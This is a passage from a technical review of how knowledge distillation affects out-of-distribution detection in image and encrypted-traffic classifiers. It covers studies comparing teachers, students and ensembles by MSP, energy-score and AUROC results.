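AUROC fell as the levels became harder, to about 0.5 at level 10. Mislabelled images may explain part of the fall, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found objects from the standard classes in more than a third of their sample from this source. Networks tend to give such images high confidence, so their classes probably end up in the hardest groups. Mislabelled images lower the scores of accurate networks most, so if distilled networks are more accurate, they would make distillation look less helpful than it is.

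### Pairs that differ only in distillation

Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks with the same design and training, except that one network in each pair was distilled from a teacher. The distilled networks detected unfamiliar classes better. Distillation helped more than any other training method in the comparison at most levels above 3, but pretraining on the larger ImageNet helped more at levels 0 to 3. The pretraining data includes the unfamiliar test classes, so the benefit may not extend to images from other sources. Adversarial training made almost no difference.

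In the 2022 version, distillation improved detection at every difficulty level and was the most helpful method at each. The results for pretraining changed more between the two versions. In 2022, pretraining helped at the easier levels but hurt at the harder ones.

Both versions show the average gain only in a chart of relative improvements, and their text doesn't state how many pairs the detection comparison includes. The 2022 version lists how many networks of each design it tested. Among the designs that appear both with and without distillation, XCiT, a type of vision transformer, accounts for 28 of the 40 distilled networks, and DeiT, PiT and ResMLP account for four each. XCiT may therefore dominate the average, although the actual number of pairs may differ from these counts because the study also treats methods that prune or pretrain a network as distillation.

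XCiT may also be an unusual case. Among XCiTs trained without a teacher, larger models tended to be worse than smaller ones at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between size and AUROC. Among distilled XCiTs, the correlation was 0.35. Distillation may therefore have corrected a weakness in ordinary XCiT training that other designs may not share.

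The companion study by Galil and colleagues tested the confidence scores of 523 classifiers, but only on familiar images. Distillation nearly always made the scores better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and its median gain was the largest of any training method. Many students were much better than their teachers at both ranking and calibration, so they can't have gained these abilities simply by copying their teachers.

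That comparison includes networks that were pruned (made smaller by removing parts) and then retrained with the original network as the teacher. The pruned networks outperformed the originals. The 2022 version reports more mixed results. Distillation from the original network seemed to improve either ranking or calibration, but not both, while distillation from a different teacher tended to improve both. Networks pruned without distillation didn't improve. These results are the most relevant to an engineer compressing a network, but they concern mistakes on familiar images. A network can get better at detecting its own mistakes without getting better at detecting unfamiliar classes. Across all the classifiers in the main study, the rank correlation between the two abilities was only 0.43.

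### Other detectors on distilled networks

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, tested nine detectors on 45 ImageNet classifiers. They argue that a detector should accept an image only if the classifier labels it correctly, so it should reject a misclassified photograph of a dog but accept a blurred one that the classifier gets right. Four of their eight test sets contain unfamiliar images. The other four contain images of known classes, including corrupted photographs, sketches and cartoons.

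Their main measure, DER99, is the share of test images that the detector wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects when its threshold is set to accept 99% of the correctly classified training images. Lower is better. To test distillation, they compared distilled and undistilled versions of five networks: ResNet-50, two sizes of ResMLP and two sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer.

MSP made fewer errors on the distilled networks, but nearest-neighbour detection did not always improve. Its error rate was 26.95 percentage points lower on the distilled ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one, but 8.96 points higher on the distilled version of DeiT-B, the larger DeiT. On the ordinary ResNet-50, the error rate was 69% with nearest-neighbour detection and 32% with MSP, so even after a 27-point improvement, nearest-neighbour detection would still make more errors than MSP did without distillation.

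This inconsistency is unsurprising, because distillation constrains the hidden layer only indirectly, and a student can produce outputs similar to the teacher's from differently arranged features. A feature-space detector that works on the teacher may not work on the student, even if MSP does.

DER99 also improves when the classifier is more accurate, which makes the MSP result harder to interpret. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of a classifier's correctly labelled photographs and 60% of the mislabelled ones. If the classifier is right on 76% of familiar photographs, the detector misjudges 0.05 × 76% + 0.60 × 24% = 18.2% of them. If the classifier is right on 80%, the error rate falls to 16.0%, although the detector is no better at judging either kind of photograph. The classifier's accuracy has no such direct effect on the four unfamiliar sets. Zhu and colleagues report the effect of distillation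 only as an average over all eight sets, so some of MSP's improvement may come from more accurate classification alone.

The definition of a familiar image also affects which detector looks best. When all of ImageNet's validation photographs counted as familiar, MSP's FPR95 on an ordinary ResNet-50 was 27.54 points worse than that of GradNorm, a detector based on the network's gradients. When only the correctly classified photographs counted, MSP's FPR95 was 16.55 points better. Counting misclassified photographs as images to reject therefore favors MSP.

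Zhu and colleagues also compared several ways of training a ResNet-50, including AugMix, training on restyled or noisy images, and MEAL V2, a distillation method that raises the network's accuracy above 80%. MSP performed best on the MEAL V2 network. This supports the result for the five pairs, but the distilled network's high accuracy again gives it an advantage on this measure.

### What the comparisons with published networks leave open

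Galil and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues mainly test whether a teacher helps a network of a given size. Detection with MSP does appear to improve. An engineer who has already chosen a small network and has a suitable teacher can reasonably expect that distillation won't harm detection and may improve it.

Larger networks tended to detect unfamiliar classes better in the study of 525 classifiers, where the rank correlation between the number of parameters and AUROC was 0.45 overall, 0.91 among standard vision transformers and 0.79 among ResNets. Some designs showed the opposite pattern, but the 2022 version found that the worst detectors were small, optimized networks. A student much smaller than its teacher therefore probably starts at a disadvantage, and none of these comparisons shows whether distillation makes up for it.

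Many published students are also not small. DeiT-B has about 86 million parameters, while its standard teacher has 84 million. It was distilled to train a vision transformer well on a limited number of images, not to make a model smaller. A student with that much capacity may be able to match the teacher and still be more confident on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones. A student a hundred times smaller might have to sacrifice one for the other.

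DeiT's distillation also doesn't use soft targets. The teacher gives each training image a single label, its most likely class, and the student learns from this label and the true one with equal weight. If the teacher gives an image the probabilities 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", its label is just "cat". The student may recover some of the lost information during training, because it trains on many random crops of each photograph and the teacher may label some of them "dog". But the loss has no temperature and doesn't include the teacher's confidence. An improvement in DeiT's detection therefore doesn't show that copying a teacher's probabilities helps.

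The distilled DeiT also has the advantage of two output layers, one trained on the true labels and the other on the teacher's labels, whose predictions are averaged at test time. If the two layers assign the highest probability to different classes for an unfamiliar image, the average will usually have a lower MSP than the more confident layer. The ordinary DeiT has only one output layer, so averaging could make the distilled model better at detection even if training on the teacher's labels did not itself make the model's confidence more informative.

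The networks in each pair also differ in accuracy, which distillation usually raises. In the study of 525 classifiers, accuracy was the factor most closely correlated with detection, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, the correlation was only 0.34 to 0.43, depending on the level.

The direct effect of accuracy is probably small. With Krumpl and colleagues' averages for MSP, a rise of 4 percentage points in accuracy would increase AUROC by about 0.009. A larger gain would need another explanation. Distillation might have given the network better features, which improve both accuracy and detection, or it might have improved the confidence scores themselves. To remove the direct effect, researchers could also report AUROC with misclassified familiar images left out. A gain from higher accuracy would still be useful to someone choosing a network, but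 it wouldn't show that the student had learned anything from its teacher about unfamiliar inputs, and other ways of raising accuracy might work just as well.

Pairs from the same design are not independent evidence, because networks that share a training recipe and a teacher also share any peculiarity of that recipe. Twenty-eight XCiTs therefore provide much less evidence about distillation in general than 28 students with different designs and teachers would.

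### Distillation as a way to build detectors

More recent image studies tend to use distillation to improve detection, instead of testing how ordinary distillation affects it. Denipitiyage and colleagues reason that a familiar image should produce a sensible ranking of the classes below the top one. If a network labels an image "dog" but gives low scores to wolves and coyotes, the image may be unfamiliar. An earlier method trained networks to produce one typical ranking for each class, which improved detection but often lowered accuracy. Their method, PL-KD, trains a second network on the first network's probabilities for each image, with a loss that also penalizes errors in the ranking of unlikely classes.

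PL-KD roughly halved FPR95 on CIFAR-10 for both near and far unfamiliar images, compared with ordinary training. Across three datasets, it lowered FPR95 by 1.5% to 54.2% for far images and by 2.4% to 50.9% for near ones, relative to ordinary training and other distillation methods. It was also up to 5.3 points more accurate than the earlier ranking method. These results show that a student can detect unfamiliar images much better than its teacher if the loss is designed for that. However, PL-KD is a form of self-distillation, where teacher and student have the same design, so it doesn't test compression. Denipitiyage and colleagues also focus on scores such as LogitGap and the maximum logit, because these tend to outperform MSP.

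*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang et al., 2026) uses a teacher to help networks trained on a single kind of image detect unfamiliar inputs. Such a network can discard nearly all the information that doesn't help it separate its classes. If it has ten classes, almost all the variation in its features then lies in at most nine dimensions. An image from an entirely different source may look normal in those dimensions, so detectors that measure distances between features fail. Pretraining on more varied images doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary fine-tuning gradually reduces the variety of the network's features and FPR95 tends to rise.

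Neither approach shows how ordinary distillation into a much smaller network would affect MSP. To find out, researchers would have to measure MSP on the same unfamiliar images for a large teacher, its small student, and a student trained directly, without the teacher.

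## What did a controlled test with swapped teachers find?

Abbasi compared how well a large teacher, its small student and a directly trained student detected the same unfamiliar inputs, using encrypted internet traffic instead of images. Distillation at a temperature of 1 barely changed how well the student detected unfamiliar traffic with maximum softmax probability (MSP). At a temperature of 4, the student did worse than both its teacher and the directly trained student. Abbasi also swapped the teacher for an equally accurate one to test whether a student's scores depend on which teacher it had.

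### A year of encrypted traffic

Hynek, Luxemburk and colleagues recorded the data throughout 2022 on a Czech research and education network with around half a million users, as they describe in *CESNET-TLS-Year22* (2024). Encryption hides the content of a connection but not the size, direction and timing of its packets. Each record, called a flow, lists these for the first 30 packets, along with summary statistics such as the connection's duration. Hynek and colleagues labelled each flow with one of 180 web services, using the server name that a client sends at the start of a connection. Abbasi withheld this name from the classifiers because a newer extension of the protocol encrypts it too.

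*Fine-grained TLS services classification with reject option* (2022) points out that unknown traffic on a restricted network may mean an intrusion or a breach of policy.

Abbasi trained the classifiers on 102 services and tested them on 19 others, of which 8 were near unknowns and 11 were far unknowns. A separate set of 13 unknown services was available for design decisions, so that nobody could tune the classifiers to the test services. All 19 had existed throughout the year and were unknown only because Abbasi left them out of training. A truly new service might also use newer software or protocols, which could make it easier or harder to detect.

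Traffic changes quickly, so classifiers trained on it become less accurate. When Hynek and colleagues trained a classifier on each week's data, accuracy averaged 96.3% in the following week and 90.5% eight weeks later. Abbasi therefore trained every network three times, starting in weeks 11, 24 and 37, and tested each version on successive windows of about four weeks until the end of the year. Nearly all of the 18 test windows had 100,000 familiar and 100,000 unfamiliar flows. The last window began more than seven months after the first training period ended.

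The student has 101,190 parameters. One teacher is an ensemble of five networks with 11.3 million parameters in total, and the other is a single, wider network with 10.3 million. The teachers were almost equally accurate, with macro-F1 scores within 0.2 percentage points of each other in the week after training. Macro-F1 measures how completely and correctly a classifier identifies each class, then averages the results, so rare services count as much as common ones.

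Abbasi chose the distillation temperature by macro-F1 alone, which gave T = 1. The resulting students were indistinguishable from directly trained ones, so Abbasi added students distilled at T = 4, a conventional value, before looking at any test results.

The design and its ten hypotheses were also fixed by then. Three of the predictions in the table count as two hypotheses each, because Abbasi tested them with both MSP and the energy score.

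| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Each T = 4 student's scores shift towards those of its own teacher | Supported |
| A T = 1 student does better than both label smoothing and temperature scaling (two scores) | Not supported with either score |
| The teacher's lead over the T = 1 student grows with time (two scores) | Reversed with both scores |
| A distilled student relies more on a misleading shortcut that it can see | Not supported |
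| A teacher that relies on a shortcut makes its student overconfident | Supported |
| The same teacher makes its student worse at detection | Reversed |
| Copying the disagreement within the ensemble preserves detection better than ordinary distillation (two scores) | Not supported with either score |

### Why swap the teacher?

A distilled student may resemble its teacher without having learned anything specific from it, because soft targets act as a regulariser and any regularised network might come to resemble a good teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues addressed this by replacing the teacher's probabilities with equal ones. Abbasi instead kept real soft targets and changed only the teacher. If each student's scores follow its own teacher's more closely than the other teacher's, regularisation in general can't explain the difference.

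To measure this, Abbasi calculated the rank correlation across individual flows between each student's energy scores and each teacher's. Even the directly trained student's scores correlated more with the ensemble's (0.749) than with the wide teacher's (0.707), probably because averaging five networks makes the ensemble's scores more typical. Abbasi therefore subtracted this difference between the two correlations from the same difference for each distilled student.

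At T = 4, the wide teacher's student shifted towards its teacher by 0.026, and the ensemble's student by 0.007. At T = 1, both shifts were 0.001 or less. The baseline preference for the ensemble was about 0.042, which is larger than the 0.026 shift, so the wide teacher's T = 4 student still ranked flows slightly more like the ensemble than like its own teacher.

The shift towards the ensemble is weak evidence on its own, since it was absent in all nine windows of the first replicate. Later experiments gave clearer results. Abbasi distilled students from two ensemble members that differed only in random seed, and each student shifted towards its own teacher by about 0.02. A student trained only on the ensemble's top label for each flow showed no shift. The teachers' probabilities, not just their top labels, must therefore have influenced how the students ranked flows.

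Abbasi writes that earlier work had not used the teacher's identity as a control, but Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) had done something similar in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* They trained an ImageNet teacher to ignore changes in colour, then distilled it into a smaller network that saw no such changes in training. The student gave the same answer to a photograph and a recoloured copy 82.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a student trained without distillation. The distilled student's figure was considerably lower when its teacher had not learned to ignore colour. Students can therefore learn a specific behaviour from a teacher without seeing the examples that produced it. Abbasi's contribution was to apply this kind of control to the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

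### Detection with MSP

Ranking flows more like the teacher did not make the students better detectors. The table gives averages over the 18 test windows.

| Network | Macro-F1 | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble teacher | 0.860 | 0.868 | 0.836 |
| Wide teacher | 0.855 | 0.851 | 0.840 |
| Directly trained student | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.835 |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 0.806 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
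| Student with label smoothing | 0.797 | 0.836 | 0.814 |
| Student of the ensemble, T = 1 | 0.806 | 0.843 | 0.834 |
| Student of the wide teacher, T = 1 | 0.806 | 0.840 | 0.831 |
| Student of the ensemble, T = 4 | 0.790 | 0.824 | 0.809 |
| Student of the wide teacher, T = 4 | 0.789 | 0.822 | 0.810 |

With MSP, the student distilled from the ensemble at T = 4 had an AUROC 0.044 lower than its teacher's. The directly trained student was 0.024 below the ensemble, so a little over half of the loss would have occurred without distillation, and the other 0.020 came from distilling at T = 4. For the T = 1 student, nearly all of the loss came from using a smaller network.

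The student was, however, about 230 times faster than the ensemble, classifying a flow in 0.08 milliseconds on a laptop processor. A directly trained student is just as fast, so the speed is a reason to use a small network but not a reason to use distillation.

The harm from distilling at T = 4 was not one of the ten predictions, and Abbasi did not test it formally with MSP. But the two T = 4 students had different teachers and almost the same AUROC, so the harm is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one teacher.

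Lower accuracy probably explains only a small part of the drop in MSP's AUROC. The T = 4 students' macro-F1 was about 1.6 percentage points below that of the directly trained student. Going by the averages Krumpl and colleagues found for ImageNet networks, an equal drop in accuracy would lower MSP's AUROC by about 0.004. This estimate is rough, because macro-F1 differs from accuracy and traffic may behave differently from photographs.

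A higher temperature can also reduce accuracy on images. In Mason-Williams and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, with a weight of 0.9 on the teacher, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowered the student's accuracy from 70.3% to 67.8%, about the same accuracy as when it was trained without a teacher.

### Near and far unknowns

The T = 4 student in this table was distilled from the ensemble. It did worse than the directly trained student on both kinds of unfamiliar service, and the gap was larger on near unknowns.

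| Network | Near, MSP | Far, MSP | Near, energy | Far, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble teacher | 0.836 | 0.872 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Wide teacher | 0.794 | 0.859 | 0.788 | 0.848 |
| Directly trained student | 0.824 | 0.847 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Student with label smoothing | 0.809 | 0.840 | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| Student distilled at T = 4 | 0.794 | 0.829 | 0.788 | 0.812 |

Abbasi concludes that the T = 4 student inherited its teacher's weakness on near unknowns. The results with the energy score fit this explanation. Both teachers are worse than the directly trained student at detecting near unknowns with that score, and the T = 4 student is worse than the directly trained student by 0.059.

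The MSP results fit inheritance less well. On near unknowns, the ensemble has a higher AUROC than the directly trained student, but the student distilled from the ensemble at T = 4 has a lower AUROC than both. Inheritance doesn't explain the loss on far unknowns either, because the ensemble detects these better than the directly trained student with both scores. Some of the harm probably comes from how the student learns at T = 4, not from a weakness in the teacher.

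The overall averages mostly reflect far unknowns, because near unknowns made up only about an eighth of the unfamiliar flows, as the two tables suggest. Distillation at T = 4 would cause a larger loss on a network where most unfamiliar services resemble known ones.

A simpler classifier, a set of decision trees that used only the summary statistics, also detected near unknowns better than the ensemble in the week after training. Its AUROC was 0.875, compared with 0.828 for the ensemble, although its macro-F1 was about 8 points lower. The trees' score was the gap between their top two classes, while the ensemble's was its energy score, so the difference in AUROC may not come from the classifiers alone.

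### Thirty-five weeks later

The gap between the ensemble and its T = 1 student narrowed as traffic changed, although Abbasi had expected the small student to lose its detection ability faster than the teacher. With MSP, the gap shrank by an average of 0.0003 per week, or about 0.01 over 35 weeks.

The student never overtook the teacher with MSP. In the first replicate, the only one that lasted more than 30 weeks, the teacher's lead stayed at about 0.026 for the first 30 weeks and was 0.011 in the last window. With the energy score, the student overtook the teacher in two of the three replicates. In the first, the teacher's AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.784, while the student's fell from 0.854 to 0.793.

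Both networks still became much worse. The student's macro-F1 fell from 0.902 to 0.687 over the same period, so an operator would need to retrain either network long before the student's slower decline made much difference.

Abbasi suggests that a larger network learns more details of the training period that soon go out of date. With the energy score, the ensemble of five networks declined at the same rate as its members, which counts against the simpler explanation that averaging makes scores decline faster. With MSP, averaging explained about a quarter of the narrowing. The gap between the label-smoothing student and the teacher widened instead, from 0.013 to 0.027 in the first replicate.

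The three replicates are not independent because 15 of the 18 test windows share at least one week with a window from another replicate. The trend is therefore less certain than Abbasi's confidence intervals imply, and it also varied between replicates. With the energy score, the gap narrowed in the first and third but widened very slightly in the second.

### A planted shortcut

A classifier can learn to rely on a clue that predicts the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. To study such shortcuts, Abbasi added a number from 0 to 7 to each training flow. Each number corresponded to 12 or 13 of the 102 services, so it narrowed the choice without identifying the service. In one version the number was always correct, and in another Abbasi replaced it with a random number 10% of the time.

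When the number was visible to the students, distillation had little effect on how much they relied on it. In the 10% version, replacing a correct number with a wrong one lowered macro-F1 by 0.196 for the distilled student, 0.185 for the directly trained one and 0.103 for a teacher with 2.3 million parameters. Both students relied on the shortcut more than the teacher, which suggests that their size mattered more than how they were trained.

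Abbasi also distilled students at T = 4 without giving them the number. Students whose teachers had relied on the number were more overconfident, with a calibration error 0.0086 higher than that of students whose teachers had no shortcut. The number probably made the teachers more confident on their training flows, and the students then copied the larger gaps between the teachers' logits.

The overconfident students were nevertheless better at detecting unknown services. Their energy-score AUROC was 0.020 higher, so worse calibration doesn't always mean worse detection. This experiment used only one week of data and did not test detection with MSP, which might respond differently to a change in confidence.

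### Scores rounded to exactly 1

Abbasi stored MSP for later analyses in 16-bit files, which rounded any value above roughly 0.9998 to exactly 1. This happened to 48% of the wide teacher's scores, 40% of those from the ensemble's T = 4 student, and 20% of those from the directly trained student.

None of the label-smoothed student's scores reached 1. Abbasi used a smoothing strength of 0.05, which sets the target for the correct class at about 0.95, so training discourages probabilities close to 1.

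Rounding can lower AUROC even when the network stays the same. Suppose three familiar flows have MSPs of 0.99999, 0.9999 and 0.97, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.9998 and 0.80. At full precision, the familiar flow scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. After rounding, the two highest familiar scores and the highest unfamiliar score all become 1. Each tie counts as half, so the two tied pairs contribute 1 instead of 2, and AUROC falls to 0.67.

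With rounded scores, the T = 4 student's AUROC was about 0.027 below the directly trained student's, compared with 0.020 at full precision. The averages over the 18 test windows come from full-precision scores, so the rounding did not affect them. Abbasi also recalculated the MSP comparisons between students in the ten hypotheses at full precision. The differences changed by at most about 0.001, and the outcomes stayed the same.

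Rounding can also affect studies that use more precise numbers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) measured how well MSP separated right answers from wrong ones when softmax ran at different precisions. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, AUROC was 0.693 at 16 bits, 0.859 at the usual 32 bits and 0.949 at 64 bits. For a less confident convolutional network, it was 0.920 at 16 bits and 0.937 at both 32 and 64 bits. The recommended remedies are to convert the logits to 64-bit numbers or to apply temperature scaling before softmax, although temperature scaling can change the order of the scores.

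Ties can also make results depend on the order in which a program sorts the inputs. *ShiftGuard* (2026) avoids this by averaging over every possible order within a tied group. Suppose a system accepts six correct answers and then two of four tied answers, and one of the four is wrong. The error rate among the eight is either 0 or 12.5%, depending on the order, and the average is 6.25%. Averaging makes the result reproducible but doesn't recover the ranking lost to rounding.

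### What distillation changes in the student

Abbasi ran several further analyses after seeing the main results, so these analyses are exploratory. Most of their MSP figures also come from the rounded scores, which exaggerate the harm to confident students.

When the detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which is computed from the network's features instead of its outputs, the T = 4 student's AUROC was 0.076 higher than the directly trained student's. The teacher's was 0.073 higher, and the T = 1 student had no advantage. The students can be compared directly because they all have the same design, but the comparison with the teacher is only approximate because the teachers' features have many more dimensions. Distillation at T = 4 therefore seems to have improved the arrangement of the student's features while making its MSP less useful.

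But label smoothing gave an even larger advantage with the Mahalanobis distance, 0.011 more than distillation at T = 4. It also did better with MSP, and it needs no teacher. An engineer who wants to use a feature-space detector on this traffic therefore has little reason to train a large teacher first.

A student trained on only the teacher's top label for each flow avoided most of the harm to MSP. Its AUROC was 0.002 lower than that of the directly trained student with MSP and 0.003 lower with the energy score. It was only 0.018 higher with the Mahalanobis distance, which Abbasi measured for this student in one replicate. The harm to MSP and most of the benefit to the features therefore seem to come from the soft targets. This may help explain why distillation did not harm DeiT, the vision transformer in the image comparisons, which also learned from its teacher's top labels.

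Distillation also harmed detection in students of other sizes. Abbasi trained students with a third of the original width and with twice the original width, and compared each distilled student with a directly trained one of the same size. With the energy score, distillation at T = 4 lowered AUROC by 0.030 for the narrowest student, 0.026 for the original and 0.017 for the widest. The MSP losses, calculated from rounded scores, were about 0.043 for the narrowest and 0.012 for the widest. Smaller students seem to lose more, which would make sense if they have too little capacity to match the teacher's full distribution.

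The teacher's design affected the energy score and MSP differently. In the first replicate, Abbasi distilled a student from a transformer, another type of network, at T = 4. Compared with the directly trained student, the distilled student's AUROC was 0.004 higher with the energy score but 0.031 lower with MSP. Rounding may account for some of the decrease with MSP.

Abbasi also tried distilling the teacher's features instead of its probabilities. For each batch of training flows, this method trains the student to reproduce which flows have similar features in the teacher. The student's AUROC was 0.001 higher than a directly trained student's with MSP and 0.014 higher with the Mahalanobis distance, and both differences could be due to chance. The method may have had little effect because it copies only the similarities between flows, while the Mahalanobis distance also depends on where each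 class lies in the feature space. Abbasi tried only one strength for the feature-matching term, so a different one might work better.

### How far the results apply

The study covers one dataset from one network in one year. It also used only one weight on the teacher, 0.9, for the T = 4 students. A lower weight would make distillation more like ordinary training and might reduce the harm.

Distillation also didn't make these students more accurate, though it often does for image classifiers. The T = 1 students matched the directly trained student's macro-F1, and the T = 4 students fell below it. In the image studies where distilled networks detected unfamiliar inputs better, they were usually more accurate too. Distillation may be more likely to harm MSP when the student can't make good use of what the teacher provides.

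The teachers are small by current standards, although the ensemble has 112 times as many parameters as the student. Abbasi kept them small because the design required several equally accurate teachers and a full set of students at three points in the year. Some recent traffic classifiers have hundreds of millions of parameters, and a student trained on their probabilities might learn something that these students did not.

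## What is lost when an ensemble is distilled into one network?

An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. It usually detects unfamiliar inputs better than one network, but an ensemble of five takes about five times as long to run. Ordinary distillation trains one student on the average prediction. The student can't learn how much the members disagreed, because very different sets of predictions can have the same average. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends only on the average, so a student using MSP could in principle keep all of the ensemble's advantage. But in most image studies, students kept only part of it, and some did worse than a network trained without a teacher.

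### Data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty

Networks that start from different random weights but learn from the same images tend to give similar answers on images like those they were trained on. Their training doesn't force them to agree on other inputs, so disagreement may be a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, use this idea to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from the input itself, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Knowledge uncertainty comes from a lack of training data similar to the input. Both are measured with entropy, H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same. If M members give the predictions p₁ to p_M, and p̄ is their average, then

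H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members is the data uncertainty, and the mutual information I is the knowledge uncertainty. It equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each member's prediction and p̄, so it is zero only when all members agree.

Suppose an ensemble of two networks classifies photographs as cat or dog. On one photograph, both networks give cat and dog probabilities of (0.5, 0.5). On another, one network gives (0.99, 0.01) and the other gives (0.01, 0.99).

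| Members' predictions | Average | MSP | Total | Data | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

A student trained on the average has the same target for both photographs, so its output doesn't distinguish the two cases. The ensemble's MSP doesn't distinguish them either, so an engineer who relies on MSP loses nothing when distillation removes the distinction.

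Disagreement still lowers the ensemble's MSP, though. On the second photograph, each member has an MSP of 0.99, while their averaged prediction has an MSP of 0.5. To keep this benefit, a student would need a low MSP on inputs where the members disagree. But Malinin and colleagues point out that members usually disagree less on their training images than on new ones, so ordinary distillation gives the student few examples of disagreement.

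### How much does disagreement help?

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, question whether disagreement among members explains why ensembles detect unfamiliar images well. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine sets of unfamiliar images, including similar classes, textures, medical images and noise. The table gives the average AUROC.

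| Score | One network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.845 | 0.867 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.860 | 0.882 |
| Average entropy of the members | – | 0.881 |
| Mutual information | – | 0.835 |
| Energy score, averaged over the members | 0.886 | 0.902 |

Mutual information, which directly measures disagreement among the ensemble's members, did worse than the MSP of a single network. It is high only when the members make confident predictions that differ. If an unfamiliar photograph leads every member to spread its prediction over many classes, the mutual information is low. It was the best score only on ImageNet-O, probably because those deliberately misleading images make the individual members more confident.

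The average entropy of the members' predictions ignores disagreement between them, but it worked almost as well as the entropy of their average prediction. Xia and Bouganis therefore suggest that the ensemble succeeds for a different reason: its members wrongly accept or reject different images, so averaging their scores cancels some of the errors.

With MSP, the ensemble's advantage over one network was 0.022. A student the size of one member would gain only that much even if it matched the ensemble's average perfectly.

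### Students trained on the average

Malinin and colleagues distilled ensembles of 100 VGG-16 networks into single VGG-16 students at a temperature of 2.5. They used the entropy of the prediction, which is closely related to MSP, to detect unfamiliar inputs. They also trained some students on the ensemble's predictions for extra images, taken from CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 students and from CIFAR-10 for the others.

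| Training data | Unfamiliar images | One network | Ensemble | Student | Student with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 0.913 | 0.945 | 0.890 | 0.886 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.889 | 0.918 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 0.756 | 0.824 | 0.738 | 0.806 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.705 | 0.766 | 0.685 | 0.742 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Scenes | 0.675 | 0.697 | 0.687 | 0.688 |
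| Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.717 | 0.752 | 0.731 | 0.731 |

The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 students trained without extra images did worse than a single network trained on ordinary labels. The Tiny ImageNet students kept about half of the ensemble's gain. Malinin and colleagues write that ordinary distillation performed comparably to the ensemble on CIFAR-100, but their figures support this only for the students trained with extra images. Extra images didn't help the CIFAR-10 students.

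The students kept more than half of the ensemble's gain in accuracy on all three datasets, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 8.0% for one network, 6.2% for the ensemble and 6.7% for the student. The students' entropy also matched the ensemble's on familiar test images, but it was too low on unfamiliar images, except for the CIFAR-100 student trained with extra images.

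The single network is an imperfect control because the students trained for twice as many passes through the data and with different regularisation. Malinin and colleagues also chose the temperature that gave the best classification, and another temperature might have worked better for detection.

Englesson and Azizpour (2019), in *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation*, found the same pattern at a temperature of 1. Their CIFAR-10 student gave probabilities about as good as the ensemble's on familiar images, but was more confident than the ensemble on images of house numbers. They compared entropy distributions but did not calculate AUROC, so the size of any loss in detection is unknown.

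They also found a partial remedy. Networks usually train on cropped and mirrored copies of each image, and a common shortcut is to reuse the teacher's prediction for the original image as the target for every copy. When the teacher instead made a new prediction for each copy, the student became noticeably less confident on images of house numbers. Malinin and colleagues used the shortcut, which may have made their students worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

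Fathullah and Gales (2022), in *Self-Distribution Distillation*, measured MSP itself. They trained five small DenseNets on CIFAR-100 and distilled them into one network of the same design. With images of scenes as the unfamiliar inputs, MSP's AUROC was 0.773 for a single network, 0.811 for the ensemble and 0.794 for the student, so the student kept a little over half of the ensemble's gain. With images of house numbers, the figures were 0.797, 0.845 and 0.780. The student's score was lower than the single network's average, but the difference was well within the variation among repeated training runs. The student scored below the ensemble on every unfamiliar dataset, with both MSP and entropy.

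Some ensembles lose much less when distilled. In *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025) distilled ensembles of five VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, also at a temperature of 2.5. With entropy as the detection score, the AUROC on house numbers was 0.894 for one network, 0.915 for the ensemble and 0.911 for the ordinary student. They repeated the experiment with 15 different combinations of five networks, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual teacher.

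Malinin and colleagues' students may have done worse because their teachers had 100 members instead of five, or because the unfamiliar images were different. When Wang and colleagues increased the ensemble from five to 30 members, its detection improved steadily, but the students' detection showed no clear trend. These students had special outputs for uncertainty, so the result may not apply to ordinary students.

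### Teachers with 100,000 members

A Bayesian teacher contains many possible networks that fit the training data, each weighted by how plausible it is. In *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks*, Vadera, Jalain and Marlin (2020) produced such a teacher by adding random noise to a network's weights at every training step. The network kept moving among weight settings that fit the data, and each setting counted as a member of the ensemble. Storing all roughly 100,000 members was impractical, so the student learned from them as they appeared.

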